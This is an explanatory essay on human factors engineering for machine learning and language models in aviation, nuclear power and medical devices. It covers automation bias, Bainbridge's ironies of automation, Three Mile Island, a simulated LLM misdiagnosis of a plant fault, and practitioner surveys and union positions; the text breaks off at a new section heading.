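# Human factors engineering for machine learning in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices

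## What human factors engineers do, and how generative AI differs from the automation they know

Human factors engineering (HFE), also called ergonomics, fits equipment, tasks and organisations to what people can and cannot do. Its practitioners, mostly psychologists and engineers, work on aircraft cockpits, air traffic control, the control rooms of nuclear and chemical plants, and medical devices, where misreading a display can kill someone. For decades the machines in these places followed rules that engineers wrote. Developers now also offer components that learn their behaviour from data and, more recently, generative models, which compose new text, images or plans. The most common kind of generative model is the large language model (LLM). In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), writing from the Halden project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, says that three years earlier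 nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence. He now discusses LLMs that would filter alarms for operators and help them diagnose faults in the plant.

Suppose that the pressure in a chemical reactor starts to climb, alarms go off, and the operator asks such an assistant for a summary. The assistant produces a fluent summary that attributes the rise to a sticking control valve and recommends switching on the override loops and adjusting the setpoints. But the valve is working properly. The real cause is a change in the composition of the feed, which the recommended actions would not correct.

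The misdiagnosis in this example comes from a simulation, but the operator is invented. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, connected several LLMs to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, with no human operator. Each model could choose only from a short list of actions, and a separate program checked every choice against operating limits. In the hardest of the dangerous scenarios, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, set to low reasoning effort, wrongly gave valve stiction as the cause, and the liquid level in one vessel rose until a protective interlock shut down the plant. When the same model was set to high reasoning effort, with the same disturbance and measurement noise, it gave the right cause and the plant kept running. Every action in both runs had passed the checks.

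Alhazmi presents this as a single case, and the wider result is favourable to the models. On the high setting, Sonnet 5 kept the plant within its hard limits in all 39 test episodes. A human factors engineer would also look at a less prominent column of the results, which shows how often the reported diagnosis matched the true cause. It matched at least once in 84.6% of the episodes and never in the other six, none of which were in the most dangerous class. The plant stayed within its limits in those six, but an operator reading the diagnoses would have been misled about what had happened.

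### The steps of the work

The usual order of work is easiest to see in nuclear power, because the regulator has written it down. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), want the concept of operations settled early. It describes who will run the plant, from where, and what they will have to do when something breaks. This matters because the new American rule for advanced reactors puts a plant that can withstand an accident without human action in a different class from one that needs its operators, and the class affects how much human factors work the applicant must do.

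Next comes function allocation, in which engineers list what the plant must do to stay safe and decide whether people, automation, a passive feature or some mixture will perform each function. They then use task analysis to work out what the operators must perceive, decide and do, and use the results to design displays, procedures, staffing and training. For the assistant in the chemical plant, an analyst would ask what the operator needs to see to tell a sticking valve from a change in the feed, and how many minutes the operator has to see it.

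Once the interface exists, the applicant has to show that it works with people using it. Crews run realistic normal and abnormal scenarios while observers monitor their workload and check whether they carry out the critical actions. Someone has to keep monitoring human performance after start-up. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, which the agency's staff apply to licence applications, divides this work into twelve elements, including a review of operating experience and the treatment of important human actions. In an older revision, hosted by EverySpec (2004), human performance monitoring is the last of the twelve.

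Developers often take these steps late or skip them. Bye complains that technology-driven projects consider the human's role in the final stage, and argues that if a person is to oversee the system, designers must plan for that role from the start. The problem extends well beyond nuclear power. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, a review covering all kinds of AI, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) observe that developers usually work separately from users and even from interface designers.

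### Three Mile Island

American regulators took up the discipline in earnest after the 1979 accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March, the main feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed again, but it stuck open. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the instruments indicated to the staff that it was shut. The indicator light on the panel showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry account, says the valve stayed open for more than two hours.

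No gauge measured the water level over the core. The staff inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank. That level was high, so they believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The NRC sponsored a study of how far the control room, training and emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the profession's American body, lists inadequate training and poor attention to the display of plant information as direct causes in its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026). It also mentions several similar alarms that operators could not easily tell apart. After the accident, the NRC engaged the society, then called the Human Factors Society, to look for such shortcomings at commercial reactors across the country. A federal rule now covers human factors in control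 room design, and NRC staff use the review model, among other guides, to judge whether an applicant meets it.

The light on the panel and the LLM's summary both give the operator plausible information that may not match the actual state of the equipment. The light was misleading in one fixed way, which an engineer could have found beforehand from the wiring diagram. An LLM can make an error in any sentence of any summary, and engineers have no comparable diagram to check.

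### Concepts for people working with automation

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The crew at Three Mile Island lacked it when they took a high pressuriser level as proof that the core was covered with water.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. An operator who reads "sticking valve" and never opens the chart of feed composition shows this bias.

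Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance warrants. For example, a radiologist with calibrated trust rechecks a tool's readings of dense tissue, where she knows it often errs, and spends less time on the rest. Bye distinguishes a user's trust in a system from the system's trustworthiness. Engineers tend to use one word for both, but he points out that a user can trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right.

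Mode confusion arises when automation is in one mode and its user believes it is in another. For example, a pilot enters a number as an angle of descent while the autopilot is set to vertical speed, and the aircraft descends much more steeply than intended. Conventional automation has named modes that a display can show, whereas an LLM's behaviour changes with the wording of the request, and no indicator shows the change. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) describe the relation between prompt and output as opaque to users, which suggests that something like mode confusion will occur with these models and be harder to prevent through design.

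Loss of skill is the decline of an ability that people rarely use, as when a pilot who has flown on autopilot for years makes a rough manual landing.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The discipline's best-known argument, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), starts from that last problem. The paper is mainly about conventional process control, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him from the system. The designer automates every task he can specify and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

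Operators need practice to take over from automation well. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a novice. That expert will have to take over when the plant is behaving oddly, which requires more skill than usual.

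Operators' diagnostic skill also decays, because knowledge of how a plant behaves grows only through use and feedback, and people retrieve it slowly if they seldom need it. Operators also keep a mental picture of the plant's current state. This takes time to build, which an operator who has to step in when an alarm sounds does not have. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process.

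Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Vigilance studies had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible when the computer decides faster than a person and uses more variables, because the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, even though the company bought the computer because it didn't think human judgement was good enough.

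She recommends that operators practice at the controls in every shift, or else in a simulator. Neither prepares them for faults that nobody has foreseen, so she also wants them trained in general strategies. The most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may therefore require the most spending on training.

Two less famous passages are more relevant to LLMs because they concern machines that advise. Bainbridge argues that operators who follow advice get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves. She also wonders how much operators will learn about a process if the display is so clear that they can take it in without thinking. A fluent summary from an LLM presents information in the same way. In one study she reports, computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and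 had to do the checking as well. She also writes that "automatic systems should fail obviously," which the summary that blamed the valve would not do.

Simkute and colleagues apply the argument to generative models, drawing mainly on studies of programmers using coding assistants. The user's work shifts from producing output to evaluating it, and people are bad at evaluating work they did not produce. Programmers in these studies could not use their intuition about where a bug might be, and some gave up and rewrote the code. The studies are indirect evidence about control rooms, because the assistants date from 2024 or earlier and programmers can pause to think, whereas a reactor keeps running while its operators decide what to do.

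Some of the objections to Bainbridge's argument appear in her own paper. She cites a cockpit simulator study in which an autopilot improved control of a complex task, though manual control had been better on a simple one, and concludes that aid is best used at high workloads. Alhazmi disputes her premise, arguing that if a machine can manage abnormal cases too, fewer tasks are left to the operator, and the operator's lost practice matters less. His results support this for the faults he tested, but those faults all came from the disturbance channels and setpoints of a public benchmark. In the dangerous scenarios, a fixed table of rules also kept the plant within limits as well as the LLM did, although it found the true cause in only 2 of 15 episodes, while the LLM found it in all 15. The experiment offers little evidence on Bainbridge's harder point, which concerns faults nobody anticipated.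 Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply her term to the discipline itself, arguing that its standard answers of training, procedures, design and automation can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

### Four kinds of software

The computers Bainbridge wrote about ran conventional software, in which engineers write out the rules. A typical example is a controller that holds the level in a tank by opening a valve in proportion to how far the level is from its target. Reviewers can trace each line of such a program to a requirement and test whether it meets that requirement.

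Developers train a frozen classifier on labelled examples, such as scans that radiologists have marked, and then fix its parameters before release. Nobody wrote the rule it applies, so engineers can't simply read it. But its answers come from a fixed list, and a tester can count how often it is wrong for each item. Bye thinks engineers can treat such machine learning as deterministic software in many ways, since testers can to some extent confirm that the same input gives the same output. He describes a learned controller for a tank in the chemical industry, in a case where a classic controller was inadequate. In a nuclear plant, he would first want such a controller to have limited inputs and outputs, so that engineers could test it for exactly its intended use.

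A model that learns in service keeps changing its parameters as new data arrive. Bach and colleagues list this among the reasons users may not know when to trust an AI system. It is also a problem for engineers, because the model in use is no longer the version they tested.

A generative model composes its answer, and the number of possible answers has no practical limit. Developers usually freeze an LLM between releases, but a frozen model can still give two different texts for the same input. Even a version that repeats itself exactly may surprise an informed user on a new input. Testing is also harder because an answer can be partly right, as when nine of a summary's ten sentences are correct.

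Designers can make an LLM behave somewhat more like a classifier by limiting its options. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that models produce false output less often when they select from a few set options than when they write open-ended text. *OperAItor* (2026) applies this idea to chemical plants. Its LLM may rank only faults already in a catalogue, and developers instruct it to give the evidence for and against each one, along with checks an operator could perform. The developers still class the diagnosis as an inference rather than a verified statement. They are right to be careful, because a list keeps a model from inventing a fault but not from picking the wrong one. Alhazmi's models also had to choose from a closed list of twelve diagnoses, which included valve stiction.

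### How a language model can be fluent and false

An LLM works on text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given everything so far, a neural network assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a text of *n* tokens the probability of the whole is a product,

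P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of one token given all those before it. Training begins with the same exercise. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, the usual objective is to predict the next word of a sentence from the previous ones, over a very large body of writing.

A language model might be given the unfinished sentence "Reactor pressure is rising because the feed valve". Many reports in its training data probably continued with "is stuck" or "has failed", so the model gives those continuations high probabilities. The alarms and trends in the prompt shift the probabilities, often enough to make the right continuation the most likely, but no step in the procedure checks the valve itself. The completed sentence is grammatical because nearly all the training text was,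 but it is true only when the evidence in the prompt and the patterns in the network happen to favour the true version.

A model can therefore make false statements even when it is given the correct data. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of models older than today's, examined 100 false statements in summaries of supplied documents. For the more capable models, 83% of the errors came from mishandling the document and 17% from bringing in an outside fact. Grammatical mistakes were rare. The usual error was a wrong entity or a wrong predicate. In a control room, that could mean naming the wrong pump, or reporting that a pump tripped when, according to the log, it started.

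Human readers take clues about reliability from style. A colleague who is guessing will hesitate or round the numbers. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* describes LLMs as statistical models that can generate false information with high confidence, and their prose gives no sign of which statements are guesses. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an LLM described the state of a test rig to operators, citing a control rod position of 65.91% and an outlet temperature of 37.71°C, and recommended moves of 5% with holds of 30 seconds. The developers judged the numbers accurate and the advice useful, and they report that the LLM flagged impossible readings such as negative flows. They may be right, but figures given to two decimal places would look just as persuasive in a summary that had the wrong cause.

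Developers can reduce these errors by letting the model write out intermediate reasoning or, as Alhazmi did, letting it query a simulator before it answers. But making wrong summaries rarer brings back the problem Bainbridge described, in which the person monitoring a machine stops checking it because it has been right for months.

### Aviation, nuclear power and medicine

The harm a wrong summary can do depends on what safeguards remain if the reader misses the error, and these differ among the three industries.

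In aviation, the regulator approves the design of an aircraft type before airlines may fly it, and crews then work from written procedures and checklists. The strongest argument for this approach is aviation's safety record. The National Academies cite a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights, a rate at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. This kind of approval assumes that the maker can state in advance what each part will do, which is hard to do for a text generator.

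Air traffic control belongs to the same industry but depends more on quick human judgement. A controller has to keep aircraft apart while they move, so advice that takes half a minute to check may be out of date by then. Simkute and colleagues cite research in which experienced controllers lost situation awareness when their role became passive, and another study in which controllers were better at detecting conflicts between aircraft without help than with an unreliable aid. Both studies examined conventional automation.

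Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to a release. Bye describes ordinary control at the centre, a safety system around it that can shut the plant down, and the operators around both. The safety system gets its reliability from diverse equipment, analogue back-up and formal methods, and he does not consider it ready for AI. He contrasts the 94% accuracy that an AI developer might advertise with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a single component need not meet the whole plant's target if other layers would catch its failure. Bye relies on this himself when he suggests that a plant might use AI safely as long as the safety claim rests on the traditional systems alongside it. The argument is weaker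 when the AI advises operators, because misled operators can override the other layers. At Three Mile Island, the operators reduced the automatic emergency cooling because they misunderstood the plant's condition.

Operators can at least shut down a reactor, but a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in flight and a clinician cannot pause a patient's condition. In medicine, a regulator approves a device for a stated use, and the hospital and its clinicians then decide how to use it in their work. Much of the safety therefore depends on local decisions, and a tool that works well in one department can mislead clinicians in another. Bach and colleagues give the example of a tool that helps radiologists classify breast cancer. The hospital must first find out whether the model suits its radiologists, who may differ from those the developers had in mind, and then fit the tool to its own computer systems,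 workflow and patients.

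## What practitioners say: interviews, surveys and professional bodies

Two researchers interviewed aviation safety experts about AI, the European regulator surveyed professionals across the industry, and the federations of pilots and air traffic controllers published demands. Most of those who gave their views spoke about machine learning, or "AI" in general, and only a few of their remarks concern generative models.

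### Ten experts on aviation safety

Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten experts in aviation safety, AI or both. Four worked in human factors, three in avionics engineering and three in software engineering. Half were in the public sector, eight were in Europe, and they averaged 22 years in aviation. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered first why flying is so safe now, then what AI might change. They sorted the transcripts into five kinds of risk, using a framework that Macrae had developed from a review of autonomous vehicles.

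| Kind of risk | What the interviewees raised |
|---|---|
| Structural | Technology that changes faster than safety checks can follow |
| Organisational | Unclear responsibility for bad outcomes; new roles for pilots and controllers, who will need new ways to learn them |
| Technological | How to certify AI; confused expectations because AI seems human |
| Epistemic (what people are able to know) | Teaching AI about rare cases; AI specialists who do not know aviation's safety culture; loss of hands-on knowledge; finding the cause of incidents that involve AI |
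| Cultural | Designs based on how managers imagine the work and not on how people do it; strain on the belief that a maker can prove safety in advance |

Ten interviews can show what experts worry about, but not how common each worry is. About half of the published quotations come from two people, I01 and I08, whom Hayes and Skogstad quote as regulators, and two of the ten interviewees are not quoted.

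The regulators worried most about the pace of change. I01 described a manufacturer that spends five years researching, testing and qualifying a component and then leaves it alone unless something goes badly wrong. AI developers keep releasing new versions, and I01 feared that nobody would have time to find out how one version performed in service before the next arrived. Hayes and Skogstad mention the sociologist John Downer's theory that airliners are reliable because their designs are stable and they have flown an enormous number of hours. If he is right, each new version of a model loses part of the record that made people confident in the old one.

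The list overlaps heavily with the challenges that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already published. Hayes and Skogstad say the risks missing from EASA's list are ones that certification tends not to reveal, such as unofficial working habits and knowledge that engineers gain by handling the aircraft.

### Whether anyone can certify a learned component

Hayes and Skogstad write in their abstract that machine learning "is banned during in flight operations", meaning that no model may learn during a flight. A developer can install a trained model if it is frozen, and the aircraft can collect data as it flies, but the developer may use those data to change the model only through further development and a new certification. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, EASA similarly says its proposed rules would require learning to happen offline and updates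 to go through a controlled and documented process. Hayes and Skogstad also report a separate restriction that keeps AI of any kind out of safety-critical systems for now.

This distinction matters to the sharpest disagreement in the interviews. I09 asked whether it makes sense to certify in advance a system whose behaviour is designed to change. I03 similarly worried that a system certified today may be a different one in five years. Both objections are strong against a model that keeps learning in service but much weaker against a frozen one. Updates are still a problem for frozen models because, as I04 pointed out, every round of training or fine-tuning can create hazards that earlier versions did not have.

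I08, a regulator, saw no paradox and regarded AI as a piece of software and a learned component as an engineering part, like a screw or a light bulb. Engineers do not know when a particular bulb will fail, but they know the mean time between failures, and the aircraft's designer decides whether the design can tolerate that rate. I08 accepted that nobody can explain a learned function in the traditional way, and wanted developers to state its performance characteristics instead. Most interviewees thought some form of certification would still be possible.

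The comparison with a light bulb is limited because a learned component fails on particular inputs, so its failure rate depends on which inputs it receives. A rate measured on test data holds only while conditions in service resemble the test, whereas a laboratory figure for bulbs carries over to service because bulbs of one type wear out at much the same rate in any cockpit. I01 suggested constraining the outputs to stay within expected limits. That would help with a component that produces a number or a label, but with free text, engineers would first have to agree on which summaries count as failures.

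I09 also had a broader doubt, which applies to both frozen models and conventional aircraft. Certification and procedures cover a limited number of situations, yet the industry treats a certified aircraft as safe if it is flown according to procedure. I09 called this a "social hypocrisy" that people accept. Commercial aviation's record suggests that it has done little harm so far, perhaps because pilots and controllers deal with the situations that the rules leave out. If so, removing those people would expose the gaps in the rules.

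### Emergencies and the limits of data

Several interviewees doubted that a trained model would be much use in an emergency. Flight operations and air traffic control produce data mostly about normal days, and I01 could not see how an AI agent would support a crew through an event it had never seen. Simulators weaken this argument. Most pilots have never had a real engine fire but practise for one in a simulator, and developers could use simulators to produce training data too. I09's objection, that much of what happens in an emergency is not recorded by any sensor, is harder to answer. For example, a pilot may smell hot wiring before any detector reacts, and a model that works from the aircraft's data would have no information about it.

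I08 made a stronger claim, that machine learning turns everything into general rules and cannot remember special cases the way a language learner remembers irregular verbs. This is wrong as a general statement. An LLM writes "went" rather than "goed" because irregular verbs are common in its training text. Machine learning has difficulty with exceptions that are rare in the training data, such as emergencies.

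The interviewees also expected people to know less about their own systems. I01 thought a controller might see the same information as before without knowing where it came from or how far to rely on it. Aircraft design engineers who used to settle a question by looking at the aircraft in the factory may instead consult an AI-generated model of it. Aviation depends on learning from small failures before they become large ones, but I02 said that after an incident it is almost impossible to work out what someone should change in the algorithm or its training. If the model is frozen and investigators have kept the inputs, they can rerun the case and may reproduce the error, but this will not show them how to prevent the next one.

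### Tools that nobody has certified

Restricting AI in critical systems works only if crews treat other systems as secondary, and I09 thought it naive to assume they would. Cockpits contain both certified and uncertified systems, and pilots have instructions not to use the uncertified ones as primary sources of information. According to I09, pilots use them as primary sources anyway because those tools are more attractive.

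This is one person's statement, and Hayes and Skogstad give no figures for how often it happens. But it is easy to believe, and it is relevant to LLMs, which anyone can use on a tablet. An airline might approve an assistant for looking up company procedures and later find that crews ask it about a warning light. An analyst who studied only the approved use would miss this more important one. Human factors engineers call this the difference between work as imagined and work as done, and it is why they watch people at work instead of relying on the manual.

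### EASA's survey of professionals

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports on a much larger group. EASA ran a three-week online survey that closed in January 2024 and received 231 valid responses. EASA (2025) published the results about twenty months later. Respondents had to be aviation professionals who worked with AI or whose work AI affected, and EASA recruited them through its own AI community and other digital channels. About three quarters said they worked directly with AI-based systems. The sample was not random, and people already involved with AI probably view it more favourably than their colleagues do. The published profile does not include the number of pilots or controllers.

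Each respondent read eight imagined situations and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The professionals were only slightly favourable, with an overall average of 4.4 against a scale midpoint of 4, which Berlenga incorrectly gives as 3.5. The table shows five of the situations. Respondents not counted in the last two columns had no opinion.

| Situation | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance | Would accept | Would not |
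|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on the ground monitors a lone pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.22 | 3.86 | 4.47 | 52% | 35% |
| AI breaks off a landing by itself; the pilot can override it | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.27 | 50% | 34% |
| AI inspects an airframe and shows green, amber or red; a human signs | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 49% | 35% |
| AI separates aircraft for years, then fails; the controller takes over | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.65 | 33% | 49% |
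| AI separates aircraft in a sector; a human colleague plans the traffic | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.78 | 58% | 20% |

The other three situations were allocating airlines to airport terminals (4.88, the highest score of all), assigning crew to flights (4.56) and speech recognition in voice communications (4.43).

The averages are less comparable than they look because the questions differed between situations. For the monitored pilot, the trust question was about whether the data would stay private, not whether the system would work. For the controller who takes over, all three questions were about the respondent's own skills after years of disuse, so the low scores in that row show that people doubted they could do the job. Berlenga also reads them as discomfort with AI replacing controllers, which the questions did not cover.

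Even so, the last two rows are worth comparing because both involve an AI system that keeps aircraft apart, a highly critical task. Respondents were fairly content when a person worked alongside the system every day, but unhappy when a person had to intervene about once a year. Part of the gap must come from differences in the questions. The rest fits what Bainbridge wrote about operators who only monitor.

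Of the 231 respondents, 171 rejected at least one situation. That is 74%, although EASA's summary says two thirds. EASA's analysis divided the reasons they gave in their own words into 2,395 separate points. About 30% of these concerned the AI system itself, including its performance and the need for human oversight, and 28% concerned harm to the people working with it. Only 6% were classed as threats to aviation safety, partly because demands for human oversight, which also concern safety, were counted under the AI system. Nearly a quarter of all the points came from responses to one situation, in which a computer monitors the pilot's body.

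Nearly all the respondents (all but four) wanted rules on who is accountable when highly automated or AI-based systems come into use. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) received 327 responses from 33 countries to its *Strategy for AI Survey 2024*. The responses indicated that people saw the CAA's proposed principles as supportive of innovation, but some uncertainty remained about what effect they would have in practice.

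### Who answers for a mistake

American law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. The experts whom Hayes and Skogstad interviewed expected no change while AI only gives advice, but disagreed about what should happen after that. One interviewee (I08) would hold the designer responsible, as for any other component, and thought responsibility becomes unclear only when people start to think of AI as a person. Another (I10) wanted the pilot or controller to keep "safety agency" and stay in the loop, even in a more supervisory role.

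These positions are compatible, because a designer can be liable for a defect while the pilot remains in charge of the flight. They are harder to combine when the pilot is formally in charge but cannot tell that the advice is wrong, because keeping that pilot in the loop mostly provides someone to blame.

EASA asked survey respondents to consider a case in which a human controller plans the traffic in a sector while an AI system, the "Digital Executive", keeps the aircraft apart. The system fails and two aircraft come too close, without further consequences. Asked who should be responsible, 34% chose the organisation that provides the air traffic service, 23% the system's designer, 16% the approving authority, 15% the manufacturer and 13% the human controller. Asked who should be accountable, more chose the service provider (39%) and the authority (27%), and fewer chose the controller (6%).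 The question stated that the system's failure had caused the incident, which made it easy to excuse the controller. A version in which the controller had seen a warning and misread it would have been a better test.

Few respondents wanted to blame the controller, but several expected controllers to be blamed anyway. "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine," one wrote. Another asked whether crews would be exempt from blame for an AI system's errors.

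The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) took up the same problem in a working paper, asking what liability and skills controllers will have if they are advised, or even compelled, to follow a machine (IFATCA, 2025). IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) gives a partial answer, arguing that controllers cannot reasonably carry full accountability for errors that originate in opaque automation, because they have no influence over its design or validation. It says that designers, manufacturers, regulators, service providers and operators should share the responsibility according to what each knows and controls.

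*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint statement by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation (IFALPA), accepts that pilots will remain responsible and argues that they must therefore keep a matching degree of control and understanding. It also warns that if liability is unclear when pilots share decisions with a machine, a pilot may choose the action that shifts the blame rather than the one that is best for the flight.

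### Skills that people no longer practise

I05, who works in the industry, described the job that automation is creating, in which people do very little for a long time and must then know the system well enough to find the root cause of a fault. Bainbridge made the same argument four decades earlier.

Bainbridge also warned that later generations of operators could not be expected to have the manual skills of the first, and I10 described how this could happen in airlines. New airline pilots now start as first officers and learn by flying beside a captain. If airlines move to a single pilot with AI assistance, beginners will no longer be able to learn this way and will have to reach a captain's standard before their first flight.

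In one scenario in the EASA survey, a controller has to take over after a cyberattack. The controller has trained in a simulator every three months but has hardly ever needed to intervene in live traffic. Respondents who objected did not think this training was enough. They most often asked for regular manual practice, with proposals ranging from at least twice a year to half of all working time. One respondent doubted that any training would help, because people come to depend on automation regardless. Since the survey records only opinions, deciding how much practice is enough would take an experiment that measured controllers' performance after different intervals without manual practice.

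IFATCA argues that the design of the work matters as well as the training. Its working group criticises "left over" designs, in which automation handles routine situations and hands rare, complex ones back to a person. It wants controllers to stay active in the core control loops, setting the strategy and keeping their own picture of the traffic, while automation offers recommendations and explanations. It also wants designers to plan for failure from the start, with clear modes, fallback procedures and displays that let a controller take tasks back quickly.

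Keeping a controller active in every loop limits how many aircraft they can handle, yet greater capacity is one of the main reasons for buying the automation. The working group does not really address this conflict. It accepts extra workload from a new tool only if safety and resilience improve in return, and it does not want shorter delays or higher throughput to count as the measure.

### What pilots and controllers ask for

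The pilots' demands are specific enough for an engineer to check a design against them. ECA and IFALPA say an AI system should present options, never a single fixed outcome, and show the pilot how it selected the options and its level of confidence in them. The pilot chooses one or none, and starts any action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that takes input from an AI system. Investigators must be able to reconstruct exactly what was on the display at any moment. Both bodies consider "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for safety systems, aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance.

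The second situation in EASA's survey would break these rules, because the system breaks off the landing by itself and the pilot can only override it afterwards. Half of the respondents would accept it. The federations are therefore stricter than at least some of the profession, though EASA drew its sample largely from people who work with AI, so the result is weak evidence about pilots as a whole. In its comments to Halldale, ECA also cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems any operational authority, even limited, in safety-critical work.

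A list of options also gives less protection than it seems to. A busy pilot may simply take the first, as people do with search results, and if the system has misunderstood the situation, every option may be wrong. Engineers cannot follow the reasoning of a large neural network step by step, so a strict reading of the demand for traceable reasoning would exclude LLMs and most modern image recognition from all of these uses. The statement does not say whether evidence from testing could make up for the lack of an explanation, and I08's proposal to certify a part by its performance works only if it can.

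The pilots agree closely with human factors engineers about trust. They want calibrated trust, and they object to regulators who treat trust as something to promote. They think trust should follow from certification, training and an understanding of the system's limits, and that pilots should challenge the system's outputs when necessary. The controllers' group likewise writes that trust has to be earned and that nobody can prescribe it.

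The controllers' position has become firmer. In IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2025), the group gave representatives points to use in debates and explicitly refrained from proposing policy. On whether the controller or the AI is in control, it asked only that everyone involved discuss the matter during design. In 2026 the same group called for designs that keep the human in control, but that document is also an information paper, which gives the group's view and is not policy adopted by the federation's members. Helena Sjöström Falk, speaking for IFATCA (2026) at an industry conference, similarly argued that AI must develop as a tool that supports human operators. Airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, also want the human role protected. In *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI*, their federation,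 IFALDA, told the International Civil Aviation Organization that the rapid spread of AI and automation brings risks from "the erosion of human oversight."

All of these bodies have jobs to defend. *Airline Pilots in the Age of AI* (Harvey, 2026), a global study of the occupation, describes pilots as facing an existential threat from AI. The pilots' federations also want companies to use flight data for AI only with pilots' collective consent, and to pay pilots for the data's commercial value. These interests are no reason to dismiss what the bodies say about safety, since pilots and controllers know better than anyone how the work is done. But requiring a human to always decide protects jobs whether or not it makes flying safer, and the federations support this demand with arguments but no measurements.

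### What they said about generative models

Very little of this testimony is about models that generate text. Hayes and Skogstad report that most applications proposed for aviation in the short to medium term are forms of machine learning, and none of the interviewees they quote mentions an LLM. The systems in EASA's eight situations monitor, inspect, allocate, recognise speech or control traffic. Two of them talk to pilots through synthetic speech, but none writes free-form advice. The closest reference to text-generating models is one respondent's suggestion that controllers who work with AI will need "prompt engineering skills".

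In their one passage on generative models, the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA warn that an AI system at the limits of its operational domain may stop responding or offer made-up solutions (hallucinations) without making this clear to the user. The warning is sound but too narrow. In HALoGEN, models made false statements while summarising documents they had been given, an ordinary task well inside the domain for which a company would buy such a tool. A pilot who expected hallucinations only in unusual situations would trust routine summaries too much.

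IFATCA, the controllers' group, is the only one to ask whether LLMs belong in the work. It sees potential for AI in improving predictions from large amounts of data, such as weather and traffic flow, and in processing voice and images. But it suspects that researchers' expectations for the core task of keeping aircraft apart are too ambitious. It writes that, despite the success of LLMs, the prospect of an application that regulators could approve and that would help to manage traffic "might be a bit blurred". The group is still working on the gap between expectations and operations and has not yet developed this doubt into a full argument.

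Some of the practitioners' general testimony applies to generative models with little change. Skills fade when either a classifier or a chatbot replaces practice, and unclear liability is a problem with both. The pilots' request for a confidence level is harder to meet with an LLM, because it will produce a percentage when asked, but that percentage may have little basis.

### Who was not asked

The interviews and EASA's survey both drew heavily on Europe, and the controllers' working group describes its active members as mainly European. Hayes and Skogstad classify their interviewees as engineers or human factors specialists, and list none as working pilots or controllers. EASA excluded professionals with no link to AI, who may have the most to learn about it and the least say in its design. The survey also left out passengers, although EASA planned a second one for the general public. EASA's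 respondents answered in January 2024, and someone who has since used a much more capable assistant every day might now trust it more, or know of more mistakes it makes.

None of these studies or statements comes from a nuclear control room or a hospital. Bye's account of AI in nuclear power is one experienced researcher's analysis, and Bach and colleagues reviewed other people's studies. Some of the aviation experts' worries probably apply in both settings. Nuclear plants also depend on designs that change slowly, so I01's concern about constant new versions should be at least as strong there. In hospitals, where clinicians have more freedom in how they use a tool, I09's warning about uncertified systems may matter more than in a cockpit. But reactor operators and nurses have different colleagues, time limits and means of checking a machine's advice than pilots do, so a designer would need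 to ask them directly.

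## Deciding which tasks a model may be given

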